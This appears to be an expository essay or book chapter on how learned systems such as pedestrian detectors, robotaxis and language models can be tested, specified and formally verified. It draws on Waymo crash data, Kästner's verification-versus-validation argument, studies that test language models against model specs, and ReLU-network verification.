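Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

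Software that rarely receives input is an exception. If a program handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight-control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, or with a detector that examines a stream of camera images.

Fixing bugs as they are found does not make the wait practical, because the frequent failures show up first and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between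 its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which roughly a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

These results don't show that such software is unreliable. A flight-control program may well meet the requirement, but engineers need grounds other than a test record to believe that it does.

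### What driverless mileage supports

Fatal crashes are much more frequent than one in a billion hours, but in 2016 showing that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers would still have taken far more test driving than any developer had done. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation made that year by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the 3/n bound with miles in place of encounters. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016).

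The blog Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, correcting this raises the required distance by about 9%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This may affect RAND's much larger estimate of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, but the 275-million-mile figure comes from the exact binomial calculation above.

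Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
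| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. To make the comparison fair, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury crash rate because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers the first 56.7 million miles.

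Researchers outside the company have found a similar effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crash reports that companies filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and kept those serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6, well below the human rate. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

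The record does not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's 275 million miles had to be free of deaths, but a motorcyclist died in a crash involving a Waymo car in September 2025. The rider ran into the back of the Waymo car and fell, and was then hit by an oncoming car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report. These comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so the death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. Even if it were the only death on record, the upper bound would be 4.74 deaths per 271.3 million miles, or 1.75 per 100 million, which is higher than the human rate of 1.09. Waymo says that it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

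Small samples can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this objection. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit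 A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) describes California data showing that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger. This could also bias the comparison, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

The data therefore support the claim that one driverless fleet injures people less often per mile than local human drivers do. RAND researchers thought such a claim was out of reach in 2016. It covers surface streets in a few cities with hardly any snow. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too little on them.

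### Independent tests that match use

The 3/n bound assumes, among other things, that the tests are independent, which is the easiest assumption to overlook. Suppose the 30,000 encounters came from 300 evening drives, and the detector's success depends mainly on the light, so that it either detects all the pedestrians on a drive or misses many of them. The engineers then have something closer to 300 independent tests, and the bound is a failure on 1 drive in 100. Thirty thousand frames of video from one crossing would provide even less evidence.

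Test examples can also depend on the training examples. Kästner mentions a public competition to recognise distracted drivers from photographs. If the organisers of such a competition divide the photographs at random, pictures of the same driver end up in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well partly because its training set included the same drivers, and its score will be higher than it would be on new drivers.

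The tests must also match the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini point out that calling a program reliable is loose shorthand for saying that it is reliable in a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and crash often at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Engineers often depart from the profile on purpose. They stage difficult situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, because ordinary driving produces so few of them. Staged tests are good for finding faults, but the share that a car passes does not estimate how often it fails in use. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a driving system "rational" if handling a hard case means it can always handle easier ones. The paper also describes "determinacy", which means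 that a car that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point would also complete it if it started partway through. Most of the eight openly available systems that Li and colleagues tested lacked these properties, so their success in a hard case does not guarantee success in a milder version of the same case.

### Software updates

The bound applies to one fixed version of a system. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector after its 30,000 clean encounters because it has trouble with people on scooters. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. Strictly, the count of clean encounters restarts at zero for the new version, and after 300 of them its bound is 1 in 100.

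When engineers change hand-written code, they can often avoid repeating all the tests. A programmer who changes one line of the brake controller can read the change and may be able to prove that the rest behaves as before. Retraining usually changes numbers throughout a model, and nobody can tell by reading them which pictures the new version will treat differently.

Engineers can instead run the new version on old situations. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Koopman, 2016), a post to a system safety mailing list, forwards a message in which Mike Ellims gives his impression that Google was repeating all its past driving in simulation after a software change. Repeating past driving can reveal situations where the new version fails and the old one succeeded. But if the new version brakes earlier, a recording cannot show how the driver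 behind would have reacted.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison, and that it assesses every new release separately before deployment. The 95% reduction therefore describes the fleet's past performance. Applying it to next month's release requires assuming that Waymo's development and checking process will keep producing software at least as good. That assumption is reasonable after years of good results, but it rests on induction from the record of earlier releases.

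A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the same mailing list, defends doing the calculation as if nothing ever changed, because evidence that is inadequate even under that generous assumption is certainly inadequate in practice. The contributor also criticises RAND for treating a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the driving only has to add to the confidence they already have. This can reduce the number of miles needed, but only as far as the earlier evidence deserves confidence, and for a learned detector much of that evidence consists of other tests.

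### Knowing the right answer

Someone also has to know whether the system passed each test. Software engineers call the source of right answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. For next_date, a printed calendar is enough, but testers have no such reference for many other programs. Kästner quotes Elaine Weyuker's 1982 remark about programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Testers can compare such a program with another that does the same job, or check only for obvious faults such as crashes.

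Labelled data only partly solve the problem for learned models, because the people who supply the answers make mistakes. If the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly people who are hard to see, the detector can miss the same people and still score 100%. The test set then cannot support a claim that the detector misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, however large the set is. Some pictures are also too dark or blurred for anyone to know the right answer. Kästner notes that a wrong prediction is not necessarily a bug.

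Crashes are hard to overlook, which is one reason Waymo's injury figures are fairly trustworthy. A detector's misses are easier to overlook. If it fails to detect a woman waiting on the kerb and she stays there, nothing happens to reveal the error. If the engineers compile their 30,000 encounters from the detector's own output, the list will leave out everyone it missed. They need a separate record of who was there, perhaps from people watching the video or from a different kind of sensor.

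### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

Even perfect tests show only how a system behaved in the past. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones without circular reasoning. The inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because supposing that nature will change tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past regularity to future regularity already relies on the assumption.

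The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, give a mathematical version of this problem for machine learning. Many different labellings of all possible pictures agree with the detector's training examples. For any picture outside those examples, the label is "pedestrian" in exactly half of these labellings and "no pedestrian" in the other half. If all the labellings count equally, every learning method is right about new pictures half the time on average, including one that predicts the opposite of what the examples suggest.

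Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that the sceptical conclusion depends on treating a learning method as something that works from data alone. Many standard methods also need a model class, which is the set of functions from which the method may choose. Engineers select the class to suit the problem. For a detector, they might choose functions that treat a pedestrian on the left of a picture the same way as one on the right. Learning theory can then guarantee that, with enough examples drawn at random from the same source, the method will probably do nearly as well as the best function in the class. But if every function in the class is bad, the result will be bad too.

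This reply shows, without solving Hume's problem, that one learning method can be better justified than another once the engineers have stated their assumptions. The engineers still have to defend those assumptions with what they know about streets and cameras.

The 3/n bound applies to any detector, whatever its model class, because engineers measure the detector's errors directly. But it holds only if future encounters come from the same profile as the tests, and a distribution shift, a change in the data the detector receives, violates that condition. For example, 30,000 error-free encounters in Phoenix give no bound for a snowy evening in Minneapolis.

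## Is evaluating a learned model verification or validation?

Programmers who test next_date compare its answers with a specification, so they are verifying it. Engineers who measure the detector's miss rate compare its answers with labels people gave the pictures. If a set of labelled pictures is a specification, they are verifying the detector too. Kästner argues that such a set is not a specification and concludes that evaluating a learned model is validation. Engineers at a Japanese car-parts maker have proposed treating the test pictures as the specification, which would make the same work verification. The dispute is largely about words, but it also affects who chooses the test pictures and when, and what they do when a model fails.

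### Kästner's case for validation

Kästner's example is a classifier called hasCancer. It takes a radiology image and some facts about the patient, such as age, and returns yes or no. A doctor then makes the final diagnosis. His argument has four steps:

1. A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. The Gregorian rules settle the right answer for every valid date, so a single wrong answer is a bug in next_date.
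2. Nobody has a specification like that for hasCancer. "Determine whether the radiology image shows signs of cancer" expresses the goal, and labelled scans illustrate it, but neither settles the right answer for a new scan. If doctors could write rules that did, programmers would code the rules and would not need a learned model.
3. Without a specification, engineers cannot establish that the model is correct. They can ask whether it fits its purpose, which means whether it is right often enough, on the scans that matter, to be useful. A hospital would not reject hasCancer over one misread scan.
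4. Whether something fits the needs of its users is a question of validation.

Kästner attributes the tolerance for mistakes in step 3 to the missing specification. Randomness does not explain it, because most trained models give the same answer whenever they receive the same image. Running hasCancer a hundred times on one scan would therefore add no information.

Kästner's conclusion holds even if one objects to step 2 that every scan has a right answer, because the patient either has cancer or does not, and a biopsy can often show which. The specification would then be "return yes if and only if the patient has cancer", which breaks Jackson's condition that a specification may mention only what the machine shares with its environment. The model receives only an image, and two patients could have indistinguishable images when only one of them is ill. The sentence is therefore a requirement,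 and checking a finished component against what people need is validation.

He also compares the stages of building a model with those of building ordinary software:

| | Hand-written software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What users need | Data |
| First step (inductive) | Requirements engineers interview people and write a specification | A training procedure fits a model to the data |
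| Result | Specification | Model |
| Second step (engineers can verify it) | Programmers write code | Tools generate the code that runs the model |
| Result | Program | Inference service |

The inference service is the program that feeds new scans to the model and returns its answers. If the model's formula gives a score of 0.93 for a scan and the service returns 0.39, the service has an ordinary bug. Programmers can find such bugs in the usual ways, because machine-learning libraries have specifications. The uncertain step is the first one, where requirements engineers generalise from what a few dozen people told them, or a training procedure generalises from examples. Either can produce something precise that does not meet the need.

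In this comparison the model takes the place of the specification, and Kästner accepts that it can be regarded as a specification derived from data. The customer who wanted Hebrew dates could have noticed the word "Gregorian" in the specification of next_date, but no radiologist can find a mistake by reading the millions of numbers in hasCancer. Kästner acknowledges that this makes validation harder for models than for written requirements. A model that serves as its own specification always satisfies it, so every question about whether the model is right about cancer belongs to validation, which can only be done by running the model on cases.

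### Test data as the specification

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae of the car-parts maker DENSO try to give learned models the specification that Kästner finds missing. They object to the common practice of collecting whatever data are available and splitting them into a training set and a test set, because the two sets then resemble each other but nobody knows how closely either matches real driving conditions.

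One proposal is that the parties to a development contract agree at the start on what the test data must contain. The test data would then serve as the requirements specification, and the training data as the design specification. Engineers would revise the training data by finding the model's weak points and adding examples. They would work on the data because it determines the model's millions of parameters, which they cannot design directly.

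The proposal includes a worked example for a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. The first part divides the test data by weather and time of day. The second part gives a confusion matrix for each condition, which is a table of how often the model may give each answer for each kind of object:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians labelled correctly | Vehicles labelled correctly |
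|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The required rates differ because the priorities differ. Many pedestrians are out on a fine day, so the model must recognise them better, even if it recognises vehicles somewhat less well.

Separate rates rule out some models that would meet a single overall target. If pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same proportions as in the data, a model that just meets every rate labels 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 88% of them correctly. A model that gets 95% right on fine days, 90% on fine nights, 90% on rainy days and only 50% on rainy nights also scores 38 + 27 + 18 + 5 = 88% overall. An engineer with a single target of 88% would accept both models, but the second fails the specification because it mislabels half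 the pedestrians on rainy nights.

Whether checking a model against this table counts as verification depends on what the table specifies. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, so 1,000 of them appear on rainy nights. The requirement could be that the model label at least 850 of these particular 1,000 correctly. Engineers can then check it by counting, without inferring anything about unseen cases. But a program that stored the 1,000 pictures with their labels, and labeled every other picture "vehicle", would pass with a perfect score.

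The requirement could instead be that the model correctly label at least 85% of all pedestrians on rainy nights. That excludes the program with the stored pictures, but the 1,000 pictures are now only a sample. To be 95% confident that the model meets the requirement, engineers need about 871 correct answers out of 1,000, by the confidence interval used for accuracies. This is verification by testing, like running next_date on chosen dates, and it is inductive.

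The proposal therefore restores verification, because it gives engineers something definite to check the model against. It also moves validation earlier, to the point where somebody has to decide that rainy nights make up 10% of driving, that 85% is good enough, and that these pictures resemble the rainy nights the car will drive in. The worked example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily such a decision can go wrong. Its confusion matrices have only two classes, pedestrian and vehicle, so they cannot record a pedestrian whom the model mistakes for empty road, which is the mistake the detector made with the man and his umbrella.

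Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from a finished method. They know of no standard way to describe a car's environment, with its wide variety of roads and traffic. They mention one attempt at completeness, a hand-compiled catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, but every combination of hazards would need its own test data. They also find it hard to define what a pedestrian detector should detect, since pedestrians may be young or old, or carry bags or umbrellas.

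They then examined SQuaRE, an international standard for measuring software quality. They checked 366 quantities in the standard against four weaknesses of learned models and found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations. One of the 20 concerns the number of incorrect functions in a product, which nobody can count if it is unclear whether detecting pedestrians is one function or many.

### Training data and the V-model

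Engineers who follow the V-model expect to trace each piece of code back up the left side of the V to a requirement. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) find that a learned component can be traced only to its training data, which they call its de facto requirements and design. Engineers cannot easily tell whether these requirements are complete. If the data lack some moderately rare case, the model may behave unexpectedly when it encounters one, and may respond differently to a scene that people consider almost the same as a familiar one.

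This description is accurate, but it would make a poor acceptance test. A model that had memorised every training picture would meet its requirements perfectly but might be useless on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the test data as requirements.

Koopman and Wagner conclude instead that some tests should try to refute the claim that the system works. Because learning is inductive, they consider it vulnerable to "black swans", events unlike anything previously observed. They fed autonomous vehicles corrupted inputs, such as NaN values and clocks that ran backwards, and often found defects that extensive field testing had missed. They also recommend assigning all the safety requirements to a separate hand-written monitor, for which engineers can write an ordinary specification.

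*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) treats data as one part of a specification, alongside written parts. Engineers and researchers at Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other organisations wrote this white paper to find out what prevents learned components from being certified. They use the word "pedestrian" to show why a written specification is not enough. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. An engineer can replace "pedestrian" with "person", but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end.

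Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. Delseny and colleagues consider it worse for learned components because the written concept is very different from the input, such as the pixels the detector receives. Labelled pictures can supply part of what the definition leaves out.

If data belong to the specification, engineers have to review them for correctness, completeness and consistency, as they would review written requirements, and show that the data represent the conditions of use. There are several statistical sampling methods for this, but Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. If engineers do not fully know the conditions in which a model will operate, they must restrict its use. The white paper also allows confidence to rest on expertise instead of statistics, in which case an expert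 judges which conditions matter and whether the sample covers them. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. The white paper lists as an open problem how engineers should find such behaviour and decide whether to accept it.

### Partial specifications

Engineers can often specify something about a model's behaviour without specifying all of it. One useful form is an invariant that relates the answers to two inputs. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation. Kästner gives several examples:

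- Cropping a scan slightly should not change the diagnosis. In symbols, f(x) = f(crop(x)) for every image x, where f is the classifier.
- If two bank customers differ only in income, a model that sets credit limits should never give the richer one a lower limit.
- Replacing "is not" with "isn't" should not change whether a program takes a product review to be favourable.

Testers don't need labels to test any of these. They can crop a million scans and count how often the diagnosis changes without knowing which patients are ill. This avoids the oracle problem, at least for the property being tested.

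A behavioural test instead checks one ability with examples made for the purpose. For the program that reads reviews, testers might write sentences such as "It isn't a lousy customer service" to check whether it handles negation correctly. Kästner regards the tested behaviours as partial specifications of what the model should learn.

Checking a model against an invariant is verification, and occasionally engineers can do it by proof. If the model is a decision tree, which reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions, they can read every question and confirm that none concerns the applicant's age. But a useless model can satisfy an invariant, just as "command := 0" satisfied the first postcondition for the brake controller. For example, a classifier that answers "no cancer" for every scan satisfies the invariant that cropping a scan must not change the diagnosis.

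An invariant can also be wrong. Another of Kästner's examples is that changing a single pixel should never change the diagnosis. But changing one pixel at a time can turn any scan into any other scan of the same size. If no single change may alter the diagnosis, the first and last scans must get the same one. A classifier that satisfies the invariant for all possible images must therefore give every patient the same diagnosis. Proofs of robustness for neural networks avoid this problem by covering only small changes to particular images.

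Kästner does not intend most of these invariants as strict rules. He would usually measure how often a model violates one and treat the result as another kind of accuracy. This is reasonable for the pixel rule, which is true of almost all real scans. But a bank might well refuse a model that violated the income rule even once, as it would refuse a next_date that sometimes skipped a day. Engineers have to decide for each invariant whether to tolerate some violations, which depends on what people need.

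### Written specifications for language models

Language models seem to contradict the premise that learned components have no specification. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) divided the Model Spec into 197 testable statements and the constitution into 205, then tested models against them in long, adversarial conversations.

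The companies use the documents both to train models and to judge them, but they do not treat the documents quite as programmers treat the specification of next_date. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents OpenAI's own tests of adherence, calls the Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also revises the document as it learns from deployment and public feedback.

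Some of the statements are precise enough to check. OpenAI wants refusals to typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) found compliance with this rule easy to judge. OpenAI's models usually complied, while Claude models, which Anthropic had not trained on the rule, often refused at length.

Ahmed and colleagues audited 16 models from six developers, using documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 118 statements in the documents, GPT-4.1 wrote requests to test it, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, for a total of 2,360. A second model then judged whether each reply complied. In the main comparison, each company's models answered the requests for that company's document and also judged the answers. Anthropic's models judged 81.6% of their own answers compliant, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These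 figures do not measure how often the models comply in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that would produce a range of good and bad replies.

Most models did badly on a statement about preventing imminent harm, in which OpenAI asked for a disclaimer and generic advice, without details of what the advice was for. In one test, the models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the judges marked them down. The judges had applied the wording correctly, but Ahmed and colleagues think the wording was at fault, because CPR can save the person's life. The test was meant as verification but ended up as validation of the document.

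Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values of a pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve computing costs, with no caveats. They collected answers from twelve models, scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantially different answers.

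They then had three of the twelve models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge the five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec by majority vote. The OpenAI judge, o3, was also one of the five models being judged. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the judges found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of cases. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. When they read such cases, they found contradictory principles. They also found gaps, where very different answers all passed and the document gave no basis for ranking them.

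The judges also often disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. On the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's complaint was enough to count as a failure. The judges are also learned components, so some of the disagreement may be due to their errors, but Zhang and colleagues traced much of it to different readings of the same principles. If competent readers cannot agree whether an answer complies with a text, the text is not precise enough to check behaviour against, and by that standard only parts of the Model Spec are a specification.

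Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that testing models is an unreliable way to find faults in a document. Models may disagree because their training differed, and outsiders do not know which version of the Model Spec a given model was trained on. If all models resolve a contradiction in the same way, their answers will not reveal it. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text of the 18 August 2026 version directly.

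Each of the 405 rules extracted from OpenAI's document has a precondition and a postcondition, much like a Hoare triple in ordinary English. OpenAI ranks the document's sections by authority, so when rules of different ranks conflict, the higher-ranked rule prevails. Two rules of the same rank are inconsistent if some situation satisfies both preconditions but no response satisfies both postconditions. Checking for such inconsistencies is a logical analysis of requirements, which can expose a bad specification before anyone builds the system.

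Checking every pair of rules would have required more than 80,000 comparisons, so Xie and colleagues sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups and had Claude Opus 5 search each group five times. For each conflict it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy the conflicting rules, and show that nothing elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without the requirement to support each conflict this way, the model reported 221, of which only three were real.

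In one confirmed case, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will read the output. One rule requires the model to translate such text without comment, and another requires it to point out a false premise. In a second case, a user asks the model to add comments to faulty code and change nothing else. The model may not make changes the user did not request, but the code it returns should also run.

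This is less like a proof than the formal definition makes it look. A language model did the reasoning and people confirmed it by reading, so the search may have missed other conflicts. One of the five confirmed cases also seems not to meet the definition. In that case, a user who has put her child at risk asks the model to tell her that she is not a bad mother. One rule says that the model *may* be polite to avoid worsening a person's self-image, and the other forbids flattery, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. The two passages still favor different responses, and OpenAI responded positively to all five reports.

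These documents weaken but do not refute the second step of Kästner's argument. Developers can write down much of how a learned component should behave, and where the text is clear, they can test whether a model meets it, which is verification. But the text leaves many cases open, and developers keep correcting it after seeing what models do. In the open cases, they are still asking whether an answer suits the people who receive it.

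### When the label matters

Two teams could test hasCancer on the same 10,000 scans, get the same accuracy and confidence interval, and disagree about whether they had verified or validated it. They would disagree only about words, because their evidence would be identical. Whether engineers call the model, its training data or its test data "the specification" is also a matter of words, as long as they know which claims the data support. Kästner's advice against speaking of "bugs" in a model or of its "correctness" is about words too, but it is useful because programmers are used to treating a single wrong answer as a bug.

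Other differences affect what a team has to do. A team that follows Kuwajima and colleagues has to decide on conditions and required rates before it collects test data, and then find examples of those conditions, such as pedestrians on rainy nights. If a team instead splits the data it already has, it can test only on what those data contain. Although Kästner uses the opposite label, he also wants teams to derive their tests from requirements where they can.

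The response to a failure also differs. A programmer fixes the code when next_date gets a leap year wrong. But if a language model fails a test by explaining CPR, training it to pass would make it worse, and the developer should rewrite the rule instead. So someone who knows the rule's purpose has to read the failures before anyone uses them for training. An automatic score cannot replace that reading because it does not distinguish a bad answer from a bad rule.

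Whether evaluation counts as verification or validation can decide who pays for a change. Suppose hasCancer achieves every rate in an agreed table, but a radiologist then discovers that it often misses cancer in adolescent girls, for whom the table has no separate rate. If the test data is the specification under the contract, the supplier has delivered what the hospital ordered, and the hospital must pay for the change. The supplier must still fix the classifier if the contract requires one fit for the hospital's patients.

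## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained network is a formula, and its engineers can read every number in it. They can therefore prove claims about it, as they can about hand-written code, if the claims are stated mathematically. Each claim takes the form "for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y". X corresponds to Hoare's precondition and Y to his postcondition. A program called a verifier attempts the proof by looking for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It may find one, show that none exists, or run out of time. Verifiers have proved claims about a network with 138 million parameters. But the claims that anyone can state mathematically about a pedestrian detector are much weaker than the one engineers would like to prove.

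### A network with two units

The usual building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. It outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and it outputs z, and "off" when z is negative and it outputs 0. Training sets the weights and constants.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

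```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y  = h₁ + h₂
```

The claim to prove is that y is at most 1.5 for every allowed input.

The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each number in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which is impossible because h₁ is 1 only when x₂ = 0 and h₂ is 1 only when x₂ = 1.

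Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a method sound if everything it proves is true of the program's actual executions. Interval bounds are sound for this network, at least in exact arithmetic. They can still raise false alarms, where they fail to prove a property that is true.

Splitting the problem by which units are on removes the difficulty:

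| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

In each case y is a plain linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. So y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The simplest kind of bound propagation carries ranges forward from layer to layer. A better kind carries sloping lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the claim without any splitting because the lines preserve how both units depend on x₂, but the bound is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.2.

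Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds. If they are too weak, it splits one unit into "on" and "off" cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits again only where the bounds are still too weak. To prove y ≤ 1.2, it could start by splitting h₁. When h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so that case is finished. When h₁ is on, the line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still reach 1.5. The verifier then splits h₂ as well and finds a maximum of 1 in both cases. It has examined three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can remove the need to check millions of cases separately.

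Without good bounds, every extra unit can double the work of verification, because a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of on and off. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn 3-SAT, a well-known logical puzzle, into a question about a ReLU network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate a condition, because 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if any of the three values is 1 and 0 otherwise. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can. This result concerns the worst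 case, and many real networks are easier to verify.

### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

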